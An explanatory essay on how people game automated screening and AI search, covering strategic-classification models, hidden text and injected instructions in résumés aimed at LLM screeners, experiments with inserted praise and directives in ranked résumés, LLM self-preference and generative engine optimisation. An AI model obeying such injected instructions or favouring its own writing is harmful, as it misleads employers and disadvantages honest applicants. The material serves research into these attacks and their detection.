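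Whether effort is productive depends on cause and effect, as in the earlier example of the employer who rewards punctuality. But an employer need not ignore everything that is only a symptom of skill. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* gives an example in which a rule based only on a symptom still causes improvement. This can happen when changing the symptom and its cause together is easier than changing the symptom alone. For instance, some applicants for a software job might find that the easiest way to produce a convincing portfolio is to learn some programming.

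In more recent models, honest effort can also win in other ways. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, assume that candidates can't be sure how many points they will gain by gaming or by improving. Improving is harder but tends to raise the score further. If it isn't too hard, candidates just below the bar game, because a small boost will probably be enough, those further down improve, and those at the bottom do nothing. For some score distributions, an employer who anticipates gaming sets a higher bar, which leads more candidates, qualified and unqualified, to improve. It also leads more of the qualified candidates to game, as in the earlier example, so the higher bar still burdens them, but now it produces some real ability as well. If improving is too hard, candidates either game or do nothing.

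Repeated testing can also change whether gaming pays, because skill lasts. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a candidate who takes a series of tests, moving up a level after a pass and down after a failure. The candidate keeps a fraction γ of their skill from one round to the next and values a reward in the next round at β times the same reward now. A point of skill gained today saves some of tomorrow's effort, so the effective effort it takes is only (1 − βγ) times the initial effort. If that is still more than the effort of gaming, no series of tests can give the candidate a reason to improve.

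With β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, a point of real ability with a nominal cost of 0.15 has an effective cost of 0.042, well below the 0.1 for a fake point. If the candidate is impatient and forgetful, with β and γ both at 0.5, the effective cost rises to 0.1125 and gaming becomes the better choice. Even when honest effort can be the better choice, the employer has to set the levels carefully, because a bar that is too high can drive candidates back to gaming or make them give up. Huang and colleagues also assume that a candidate has to repeat the work of faking in every round. That is true of cheating in an exam, but a false line on a résumé can be reused with no further effort.

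### Do real candidates behave like this?

These models usually assume that candidates know the rule. Hardt and colleagues wanted rules that would still work once published, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In practice, people may learn the rule slowly. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations, and suggest that a designer could raise the threshold gradually as this knowledge spreads. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for candidates who don't fully understand either the rule or how their features affect one another.

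The designer has to know what gaming costs. Suppose new software halves the cost of a faked point from 0.1 to 0.05. It is then worth faking up to twenty points, so a bar of 80 lets in everyone from 60 upward, which is the original problem again. The employer could raise the bar to 90. But on a test with a maximum of 100, no bar restores the right selection once a point costs less than about 0.033, because it is then worth it for some unqualified candidates to fake a perfect score.

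Smaller errors about costs may matter less. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue spammers would lose by changing their messages. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the estimate was well off and there was only a little gaming. They can also get arbitrarily close to the best possible rule when costs have a simple form, as with the price of extra books. For general costs, however, they prove that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about finding a rule that only has to be better than those close to it.

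The assumption that candidates respond rationally is weaker still. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, ran user studies and found that people tended to underestimate the most important feature and overestimate the least important one. The bias grew with more features or less equal weights. They also show that these misjudgments can harm an employer as well as help, because some qualified candidates stop short of the bar or don't try, and some unqualified ones overshoot and get in. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites this kind of evidence as a reason to model how people actually weigh gains and losses.

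The case for a higher bar depends on this assumption. With the bar at 80, the employer selects correctly only if every qualified candidate between 70 and 80 games. Suppose only half the people who could benefit from gaming do it, because the others are honest or don't know how. The employer then turns away one qualified candidate in six and makes as many mistakes as it would have with the bar at 70. If fewer than half game, raising the bar causes more mistakes than it prevents. Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in only about 1% of real résumés. That is just one tactic, but if gaming as a whole were that rare, an employer who raised the bar to 80 would make 99 times as many mistakes as one who left it at 70.

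Finally, the models treat each candidate's decision as independent of everyone else's. When places are limited, the score a candidate needs depends on what the others do, so candidates can't tell whether gaming is worthwhile without guessing how many rivals will game too.

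## How do job applicants game automated screening, and how often?

Estimates of how many job applicants hide text in their résumés range from about 1%, based on inspecting real files, to 41%, based on asking people what they do. Far more applicants have an LLM write part of their application, which is often honest but may still raise their score.

### Hidden text in real résumés

Zhang and colleagues worked with hireEZ, a recruitment-software company, on 196,682 résumés with personal details removed. Of these, 83,277 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and date from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to store and sort applications, and go back to July 2019.

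The researchers built two detectors. The rule-based one searches a file for text that a reader probably can't see, then uses an LLM to judge whether each passage looks like deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. The image-based one gives a model pictures of the pages and the text that software extracts from them, and the model identifies any text missing from the pictures. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés from the job-matching product and checked samples by hand.

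| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image-based only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Most of the rule-based detector's false alarms came from design elements and template leftovers. The image-based detector sometimes flagged visible text as hidden.

For the full count, the researchers used the rule-based detector, which is far cheaper. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of those from the job-matching product and 0.91% of those from tracking systems. They call this a lower bound because the detector misses some cases, but about 14% of its flags are false alarms. In the sample that both detectors processed, these errors roughly cancel. The rule-based detector flagged 1.28% of résumés, and removing its false alarms and adding the cases that only the other detector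 caught gives about 1.17%. The number of cases that both detectors missed is less certain. A hand check of 100 unflagged résumés found none, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 3% among unflagged résumés, so it can't rule out a true overall share of around 4%.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions to the software (90.5% in the job-matching set and 95.7% in the tracking-system set). Their hidden text was ordinary résumé material, most often a list of skills, but sometimes work experience, credentials or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this tactic is more reliable than hiding instructions. Screening software often sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, then matches them against the job. An extra skill can raise the score at that stage, whereas the software may discard an instruction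 before any LLM reads it. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before LLM screening became common, so most of what the study calls prompt injection is an older practice.

The rest tried to tell the screener what to conclude, and about 60% of these combined several kinds of instruction. None used the computer-optimised strings studied in much of the academic work on prompt injection.

The study did not check whether the hidden qualifications were true. Some applicants may not have known about the text because they used templates that already contained it, according to *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), written for Duke University, where two of the researchers work. The 1% figure is therefore the share of résumés with suspicious hidden text, and the share of applicants who lied this way could be smaller. Rates differed only modestly between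 groups. Entry-level and executive applicants had above-average rates, managers had the lowest, and technology applicants were close to the average.

The study also measures attempts rather than success. The résumés came with no record of who got an interview, and the researchers chose not to try hidden text on live hiring systems, partly to avoid harming applicants. One of them, Neil Gong, told Kingery that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study didn't test that. At hireEZ, people make the final screening decisions. Evidence on whether hidden text works has to come from controlled experiments, including one in which several applicants inject text at once.

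### Is hidden text becoming more common?

The paper's detailed figures show a rise followed by a fall, although its abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the tracking-system résumés, the share with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the job-matching résumés, which cover only the later part of this period, the share fell from about 1.5% to about 1.0%.

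The number of manipulated résumés still grew, and Kingery reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share fell by a third over the same period, the total number of résumés passing through the product must have grown about tenfold. The count matters to hireEZ, which has to deal with the manipulated files, but the share, which has gone down, is the more useful figure for an applicant who wants to know how common hidden text is among rivals.

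Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. Applicants may also have moved to tactics that don't involve hidden text, such as having an LLM rewrite the visible page. However, instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in the newer job-matching set but only 4.3% in the older one, so this less common tactic may be growing.

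### Why other estimates are higher

ManpowerGroup, the largest staffing firm in the United States, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star (2025). But the firm's head of AI told The Independent that the 10% applies to résumés scanned by one new system, and that the overall share is probably a "single digit percentage". A firm that counted all hidden text, including accidental leftovers, would also get a higher figure than a study that tried to exclude them.

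Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 1,200 US job seekers for *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). Of these, 41% said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters, and 52% of the rest said they were considering it. Yet only about 1% of the résumés Greenhouse scans contain hidden prompts, according to a *New York Times* article summarised by the firm ESP IT.

Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people who have ever used the tactic, while a scan counts résumés. But that can't easily explain all of it. If 41% of applicants accounted for the 1% of résumés with hidden text, each would be using it in only about one application in forty, which seems unlikely because people tend to reuse their résumés. Some respondents may have had ordinary tailoring in mind, such as adding visible keywords. The scans are better evidence of what employers receive. Even 41% would be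 too low to justify the higher bar in the earlier example of the employer's test.

### How many applicants use AI?

In late 2024, the research firm Gartner (2025) surveyed 3,290 job candidates, and 39% said they had used AI while applying. Of those, 54% had generated text for a résumé (about 21% of all candidates surveyed). Cover letters were another common use, and 36% of the AI users had generated text for a writing sample, which is meant to show how well the applicant writes.

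Use has probably grown since then. CharityJob's *AI in Job Applications 2026*, a survey of 3,207 candidates in the British charity sector, found that 64% had used AI to help with an application, compared with just under half the year before. Greenhouse's figure for US job seekers in 2025 was 74%, but it covers personal use of AI more broadly. These surveys covered different groups and used different questions, so CharityJob's year-on-year comparison is better evidence of growth than a comparison between surveys.

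None of these figures measures gaming, because an applicant may use AI to correct grammar, to invent a job or for something in between. Figures on interviews are ambiguous too. Greenhouse found that 36% of US job seekers had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background on video, and 37% of those did so to hide physical appearance or identity traits. If an interviewer is biased against those traits, hiding them may make the assessment more accurate.

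Applicants also disagree about what will pass screening. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, November 2026) reported that people were rewriting their CVs to get past AI screening. *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley), published earlier that month, described young job seekers rewriting theirs because they worried about sounding like AI.

### Do screeners prefer their own writing?

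If an LLM prefers the style of its own writing, an applicant can gain points by using the same model as the employer. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were widely used. They removed the short summary from each résumé and had an LLM write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the rest. The same LLM then compared its summary with the original and chose the stronger candidate. The researchers repeated this with nine models.

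The larger models showed a self-preference of 67% to 82% after the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and grammar. These figures are the gap, in percentage points, between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human-written one. A gap of 67 points means about 83% against 17%, and a gap of 82 points means 91% against 9%. An earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues gave 68% to 88%, which is why the quoted figures vary. The researchers also paid 18 people to judge a small number of pairs. Three of the models still chose their own summaries even where people thought the human-written one was better.

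Critics correctly object that the experiment replaced only the résumé summary and that the models judged only that summary. The models never saw the work history, education or skills sections, although the paper often refers to comparing résumés. The results therefore concern short summaries read in isolation.

The LLM-written summaries often contained more information than the applicants' own. In one of the paper's examples, the applicant wrote about having a friendly attitude and solving customers' problems. The LLMs' versions added a degree, a second language and high customer-satisfaction ratings from the rest of the résumé. A judge who saw only the two summaries had good reason to prefer the fuller one, but a recruiter with the whole résumé would have found the same facts either way. The statistical adjustment included measures of how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé,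 but it may have removed only part of this advantage.

Xu and colleagues ran a fairer check in which the LLMs polished the applicant's own summary and were told not to add anything. For the six models with the strongest self-preference in the main experiment, the paper's regression results imply a self-preference of about 47% to 69% in this check, meaning the models still chose their own version roughly 73% to 84% of the time. GPT-4o's self-preference fell the most, from 82% to 49%. Facts the LLMs added therefore explain some of the original result but probably not most of it.

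It is less clear whether the models prefer their own writing to that of other LLMs. GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference either way, while DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 to 16 points after adjustment. An applicant who uses any capable LLM may therefore get much of the benefit without knowing which one the employer uses.

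### From a preference to a place on the shortlist

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had two versions of five candidates, one with the original summary and one with a summary written by the screening model. The model had to pick four of the ten versions. Those with its own summary were between 23% and 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are ratios or differences between probabilities. If they are ratios, an average of 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places went to versions with the model's summary, compared with two under a neutral screener. If they are differences, the average was 2.6 to 3.5.

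In this simulation, exactly half the pool uses the screener's model, so the result approximates the incentive to use that model when half of applicants do. It doesn't show what would happen if everyone used it. It also doesn't measure validity, since each candidate competes against a copy with identical qualifications. The screener again received only summaries.

A study of newer models suggests that the effect shrinks when the screener also sees the applicant's CV. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine LLMs score applications from one to ten, with cover letters written by eleven different models. When the screeners saw only the letter, the favourite model's letters scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Some self-preference remained, at most 0.22 points,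 though Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. By comparison, when the models scored CVs alone, well-matched candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

Small advantages can still decide close cases. In the worst pairing that Pagan and colleagues tested, the stronger half of the candidates used a small free model and the weaker half used one of the models the screeners favoured. As a result, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places, in addition to those displaced by the usual noise. But every candidate in the study used AI, so the results can't show how much an AI-written application gains over a human one.

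Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested complete, synthetic résumés. They presented the same facts in different ways, such as in longer text, in paragraphs instead of bullet points, or in AI-polished prose. Small open models changed their decision about which of two candidates was better in 28% to 46% of cases. They changed both candidates' résumés in the same way, so this shows that the decisions were unstable, not that AI polish gives an advantage. Larger models may be more consistent.

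Together, these studies make it likely that LLM screeners reward some AI-written text for its style. The figures of 67% to 82% and 23% to 60% should not be applied to whole résumés, because the advantage there is probably smaller and none of these studies measured it.

### How employers screen

An applicant gains from an LLM's preferences only if an LLM does the screening, and it is hard to find out how often that happens. The most common figure, which The Star attributes to the World Economic Forum, is that about 90% of employers use AI to filter or rank résumés. HRreview describes the same estimate as covering "some form of automation", which could include a simple keyword filter. Castleman and colleagues write that 90% of employers "allegedly" rely on such tools.

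Survey estimates of how many employers use AI to screen applicants vary widely. The trade publication UNLEASH reports that 25% of hiring managers in Greenhouse's 2025 survey did so. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, a 2026 survey by MyPerfectResume, which sells résumé tools, found that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions, and 65% said that AI rejects some candidates before a person sees them. These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because employers can use AI in hiring decisions without having an LLM score résumés. Applicants can notice AI interviews more easily than AI screening. HR Dive reports that 63% of the 2,950 job seekers in a 2026 Greenhouse survey across five countries had been through an AI interview, up 13 percentage points in six months.

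Recruiters may not know what their own screening systems reward. In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 8% of US recruiters had no idea what their algorithms prioritise, and only 21% were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates. Applicants know even less, so most are tailoring their applications to a screener they can't identify, and some may be doing so for employers that don't use one.

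## What happens to the advantage when many competitors use the same tactic?

Suppose an evaluator ranks ten equally good candidates, and a tactic lifts everyone who uses it above everyone who doesn't. With no one using it, each candidate's average rank is 5.5. A candidate who is the only one to use it ranks first, an average gain of 4.5 places. If all ten use it, each candidate's average rank is 5.5 again, so the average gain is zero.

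### Sharing out the top places

The same reasoning works for any adoption rate. With N candidates, the average rank without gaming is (N + 1)/2. If k of them adopt the tactic, they fill ranks 1 to k between them, so their average rank is (k + 1)/2. Their average gain over baseline is the difference:

(N + 1)/2 − (k + 1)/2 = (N − k)/2

With ten candidates, the average gain is 4.5 places for one adopter, 2.5 for five and 0 for ten. Each new adopter lowers the average gain by half a place. The adopters' gains come from the abstainers, who each drop k/2 places on average when k candidates adopt the tactic. When nine candidates game, the tenth comes last, which is one reason candidates keep adopting a tactic after its average gain has fallen almost to zero.

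Most tactics are weaker than this one. Suppose an adopter outranks an equally good abstainer with probability p, where p = ½ means the tactic does nothing. An adopter still beats half of the other adopters, as before, so the whole gain comes from the N − k abstainers, and its average size is

(N − k)(p − ½).

A tactic that wins 60% of these contests lifts a sole adopter among ten by 0.9 places, and each of five adopters by 0.5.

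When every competitor in a complete ranking uses the same tactic, their average gain in rank is zero, because the ranks always add up to the same total (55 for ten competitors). This is true of any tactic, so finding it in an experiment is not evidence about a particular one. Experiments are more useful for measuring how much the first adopter gains and how quickly that gain shrinks as others adopt the tactic.

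How much the advantage falls also depends on what a high rank brings. If there is one job, a sole adopter's chance of getting it rises from 10% to 100%, while five adopters each have a 20% chance. Each of the five keeps more than half of the sole adopter's gain in rank, but only a ninth of the gain in the chance of getting the job. If there are three interviews, up to three adopters are each certain of one, and the advantage starts to shrink only when a fourth candidate adopts the tactic.

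When there is a threshold but no limit on places, as in the earlier example of the employer who interviews everyone above a certain score, the tenth candidate to use the tactic can gain as much as the first. The gain lasts until the employer raises the threshold. In the model in *Strategic Ranking*, by contrast, candidates compete for rank, and they all make an effort but end up in the order they started in.

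### Inserted praise in ten résumés

Baxi and colleagues ran an experiment close to this arithmetic. They gave two LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, a job advertisement for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic résumés to rank from best to worst. In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In another, half had ten years and half had five.

The researchers then inserted praise into some of the résumés. The descriptive version was "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate." The instructive version told the model to classify the candidate as fully qualified and superior to all the others, whatever the résumé contained. They shuffled the résumés in every round. They ran 100 rounds with a single adopter and 30 with several, and tried every possible group of adopters. There are 252 possible groups when five of the ten candidates use the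 tactic.

The table shows the average number of places a sole adopter gained. The last column shows the maximum possible average gain, which would require every sole adopter to move to first place. For the mixed pool, this maximum assumes that the model ranks candidates by experience when nobody games, so the stronger five start at an average rank of 3 and the weaker five at 8.

| Sole adopter | Inserted praise | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Ceiling |
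|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Descriptive | 4.158 | 0.638 | 4.5 |
| One of ten equals | Instructive | 4.086 | 2.364 | 4.5 |
| Stronger candidate, mixed pool | Descriptive | 1.456 | 0.112 | 2 |
| Stronger candidate, mixed pool | Instructive | 1.964 | 1.028 | 2 |
| Weaker candidate, mixed pool | Descriptive | 3.038 | −0.044 | 7 |
| Weaker candidate, mixed pool | Instructive | 6.496 | 2.636 | 7 |

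Among equal candidates, one sentence of praise put a résumé at or near the top with DeepSeek-V3.2. By the formula above, its gain of 4.158 places means it outranked about 96% of its rivals. With GPT-4o-mini, a résumé with the instruction outranked about 76% of rivals, and one with the descriptive praise about 57%. The 57% figure is hard to reconcile with Baxi and colleagues' report that the descriptive praise raised a résumé's rank in only 7.4% of cases. To produce the average gain of 0.638 places, those résumés would have had to rise by an average of at least 8.6 places, out of a possible nine. Either the praise helped only candidates near the bottom, or one of the two reported figures is wrong.

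As more of the equal candidates adopted the praise, their average gain with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the evaluator fell steadily. Both the gain and the share of adopters who rose at all approached zero once about eight in ten were using it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern with the instruction, but it responded only slightly to the descriptive praise at every level of adoption.

Arithmetic explains most of the fall in the average gain, because eight adopters can rise by at most one place on average. But it doesn't explain the fall in the share who rose. If eight candidates move ahead of the other two and keep their order among themselves, two thirds of the eight still pass someone. If the true share was close to zero, the praise must also have lost some of its effect on the models, which may give less weight to a sentence that appears on nearly every résumé.

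In the mixed pool, when DeepSeek-V3.2 read the instruction, a weaker candidate who was the only one using it rose in 93% of rounds and finished at an average rank of 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice the experience. Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which fits some of their results but understates this one. The gains again shrank as more candidates of the same strength used the instruction. The researchers never had stronger and weaker candidates use it at the same time, so the experiment can't show whether the ranking recovers when everyone does.

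The experiment used one job, one résumé template and two fixed sentences, and the candidates' quality differed only in years of experience. Real applicants differ in many ways at once and can tailor what they insert. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from July 2024, and both models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The sizes of the gains may therefore be a poor guide to the gains possible with current screeners. The decline is more likely to carry over, since much of it occurs because the candidates share only ten ranks.

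### When the tactic itself wears out

Chu and Hou (2026) separate the two reasons for the decline more clearly in *Incumbent Advantage*, a study of product recommendations. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash choose one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. When the products had identical ratings, prices and ingredients, the models recommended the real brand every time.

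Chu and Hou then added authoritative marketing language, including made-up clinical evidence, to the descriptions of one, three, six or all nine invented brands. The real brand kept a neutral description. Invented brands without the marketing language received no recommendations, so all the recommendations the real brand lost went to the invented brands that used it.

| Adopters | Real brand's share | All adopters' share | Share per adopter |
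|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | – |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 24.6% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |

With three adopters, each received 15%. An even split of the first adopter's share would have given each about 27%, but their combined share also fell. Chu and Hou's explanation is that claims shared by many brands no longer distinguish any of them, so the models default to the familiar brand.

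The models differed in how soon this happened. With three adopters, the real brand had recovered to 72% of recommendations from Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% from GPT-4o-mini. A tactic can therefore lose its advantage at quite different adoption rates depending on the evaluator. The recovery in this test also depended on the models already knowing the brand, and a pool of unknown applicants has no equivalent.

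### Optimising web pages for AI search

AI search engines retrieve web pages and have an LLM write an answer that cites them. Website owners want their pages to feature prominently in these answers, and rewriting pages for this purpose is called generative engine optimisation (GEO).

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) is the source of both the term and the widely repeated claim that GEO can raise a page's visibility by up to 40%. For each query, the researchers took Google's top five results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had an LLM rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

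Visibility here means a page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight given to sentences near the beginning. The five pages' shares add up to 100, so a typical page has about 20. Adding quotations raised the average from 19.3 to 27.2, an increase of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, while stuffing the page with keywords, an old tactic from ordinary search optimisation, lowered it to 17.7.

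GEO isn't always gaming, because adding a relevant statistic from a reliable source makes a page better. But in one example from Aggarwal and colleagues, the rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and work without citing a source, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. If the figure was invented, the page gained that visibility through gaming.

The researchers also rewrote all five pages at once, and the effect depended on a page's original rank. When every page added citations, the visibility of the page that Google ranked fifth rose by 115% on average, while that of the top-ranked page fell by 30%. The average change across the five positions was an increase of about 25%, even though total visibility can't rise because the shares always add up to 100. The average is positive because each change is measured against the page's original share.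 A page that goes from 8 to 17 more than doubles its share, while one that goes from 30 to 21 loses the same nine points but only 30% of its share.

Aggarwal and colleagues see this as good news for small websites, and it might be if those pages deserved more attention than Google gave them. But their measure doesn't distinguish a deserving small site from a poor page that has added references.

### A larger test finds much less

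*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar rewrites on more than 1,900 queries in six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. It measured how many places earlier the LLM cited a page after its owner rewrote it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the search engine's LLM, only 3 of 54 pairings of method and domain produced a statistically significant improvement. The largest was an average gain of 0.36 places in retail, from putting a summary written for LLMs at the top of the page. Even there, 61% of products kept the same rank, 26% rose and 13% fell. The same method gained 0.24 places in video games, and a combination of several rewriting styles gained 0.18 in retail. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain.

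The order in which the LLM received the pages mattered far more. Moving a retail product to the top of the list given to the LLM raised it by 2.77 places on average, nearly eight times the effect of the best rewrite. In the other domains, the gain was between 0.70 and 1.89 places. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search optimisation, which tries to improve a page's position in the retrieved results, is still essential. The comparison is a little unfair to rewriting, because anyone can have an LLM rewrite a page, but a website owner has to compete for first place in the results, which the researchers simply assigned.

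They also increased the number of adopters from one to ten, using the two best methods in retail and video games. The average gain fell steadily towards zero at full adoption, roughly as the formula predicts for a weak tactic. A gain of 0.36 for a sole adopter corresponds to outranking an unchanged rival about 54% of the time, and it would fall to 0.2 with five adopters. Puerto and colleagues describe GEO as a zero-sum game, but any contest for rank is zero-sum, however well the tactic works.

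### Why the two results differ

Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the metrics, and they are partly right. Suppose an answer takes 20 of its 100 words from a page and cites that page third. The page's owner then adds a quotation to it, and the next answer takes 28 of its 100 words from the page but still cites it third. The page's share of the text has risen by 40%, but its citation rank hasn't changed.

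But they also write, misleadingly, that the original results get worse once word counts are adjusted for position. The adjustment lowers the figure for quotations from 27.8 to 27.2 and the baseline from 19.5 to 19.3, so the improvement stays at about 40%. The original experiment found a large effect on how much of the answer came from a page, but it didn't measure whether the LLM cited the page ahead of its rivals.

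The models and tasks also differed. The web-question domain, which also had five pages per query, is the closest match to the original test. There, adding quotations left the average rank unchanged, and adding statistics worsened it by 0.53 places.

Even studies that measure rank can disagree. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied ten rewriting styles to descriptions of products and other items, and shuffled each list ten times to average out the effect of order. With GPT-4o-mini, combining the styles gained the equivalent of about 0.7 places in a list of ten, compared with the 0.18 that Puerto and colleagues found for retail. With Mistral-7B, another small model, the gain was 2.5 places.

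Nimase and colleagues also scored one set of manipulated texts with two evaluation scripts. The average gain was five times larger with the script that came with the manipulation method than with the shared script. The scripts differed in query wording and list format, among other things. Any single figure for GEO's effect, whether 40% or nearly zero, therefore depends heavily on the details of the test.

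Both the original experiment and C-SEO Bench start with pages that a search engine has already retrieved. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) considers this the main limit on the 40% figure. Rewriting a page can make an LLM more likely to use it but a search engine less likely to retrieve it. Martinez cites SAGEO Arena, an experiment that included retrieval and covered 171,003 documents. Rewriting only the body of a page reduced its average presence in the top 20 results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%.

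Evidence from live search engines also suggests that retrieval affects which pages get cited. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over two 90-day periods. Among pages from the same website, a page's properties explained 2.8% of the variation in citations by ChatGPT, while whether ChatGPT's own search had retrieved the page explained 32%. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions did better. Matching the questions could be an honest improvement if the page also answers them.

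### Do the tactics work on newer models?

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original GEO tactics on the original test queries with two newer models, though not the latest ones. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, adding quotations raised a page's share from 20.03 to 21.96, an increase of about 10%, compared with 41% in the original study. With Llama 3.3 70B, the increase was about 12%. The best single tactic also changed. With gpt-oss-120b, making the page more concise worked best, raising its share by 17%.

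Which tactics work also seems to vary with the subject. In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) rewrote web pages about elections to increase a candidate's or party's exposure in AI answers. Better organisation and stronger argument helped more than added evidence, although quotations and statistics had done best in the original experiment. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) recommends retesting GEO strategies whenever the model behind the search engine changes.

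Automated optimisation has become more effective even as fixed recipes have weakened. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a small model to read all the competing pages and choose a combination of tactics for the page it was promoting. This raised the page's share by 63%, to 32.62, but an LLM's score for how faithful the rewritten pages were to the originals fell from 8.29 to 4.90. That score doesn't separate useful additions from invented ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from gaming.

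The same researchers then rewrote some or all of the page's four rivals, using a mixture of other tactics. The gains from every method shrank as more rivals were rewritten. The researchers' own method held up best, and its share was only 11.4% lower with all four rivals rewritten than with none. But none of those rivals used that method. If all five pages had used it, their average share would still have been 20%, because the shares add up to 100%.

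A page that used a single common tactic could end up worse off than if no page had been rewritten. With gpt-oss-120b, a page that added quotations had an average share of 19.60 across all levels of competition, from zero to four rewritten rivals. That is slightly below the 20.03 it would have had without any rewriting, but an unchanged page averaged only 17.99.

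## Why does gaming spread even when it stops paying?

An applicant deciding whether to game a screener has no control over whether rivals game it, so they can only compare gaming with abstaining, given what rivals do. Their incentive to game can therefore stay large even when gaming no longer leaves them better off than if nobody gamed.

### The incentive to adopt

Take the earlier contest in which N equally good candidates compete for rank, and a tactic lifts everyone who uses it above everyone who doesn't. Suppose m of a candidate's rivals game. If the candidate abstains, those m finish ahead, and the candidate shares ranks m + 1 to N with the other abstainers, for an average rank of (N + m + 1)/2. If the candidate games, they share ranks 1 to m + 1 with the other adopters, for an average of (m + 2)/2. The difference is

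(N + m + 1)/2 − (m + 2)/2 = (N − 1)/2.

The number of rivals who game, m, cancels out. With ten candidates, switching from abstaining to gaming is always worth 4.5 places.

| Rivals who game | Average rank if abstaining | Average rank if gaming | Incentive to adopt | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

A candidate who games always beats rivals who abstain, instead of beating them half the time, and has an even chance against rivals who game, instead of always losing to them. Either change is worth half a place per rival, so with nine rivals the candidate gains 4.5 places on average, however many of the others game. With N candidates, a weaker tactic that beats an equally good abstainer with probability p gains (N − 1)(p − ½) places, or 0.9 places against nine rivals if it wins 60% of the time.

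Now suppose that to game, each candidate has to give up something worth as much as one place. All ten game, and each ends up with the average rank they started with, but without what they gave up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because they would all be better off if nobody gamed, but anyone who stops alone falls to last.

If only first place matters, the incentive to game does shrink as more candidates do it. With one job, gaming raises a candidate's chance by 90 percentage points when no rival games, by 50 when one does and by 10 when all nine do. If gaming costs 15% of the job's value, adoption stops at six candidates, because a one-in-six chance is worth about 17% of the job and a one-in-seven chance about 14%. Each of the six then has a net expected gain of under 2% of the job's value, compared with 10% if nobody had gamed. With three interviews on offer, the incentive first grows from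 70 points to 87.5, because the first two adopters take interviews from the abstainers and not from each other. It then falls to 30 when all nine rivals game.

### Reading the incentive from published averages

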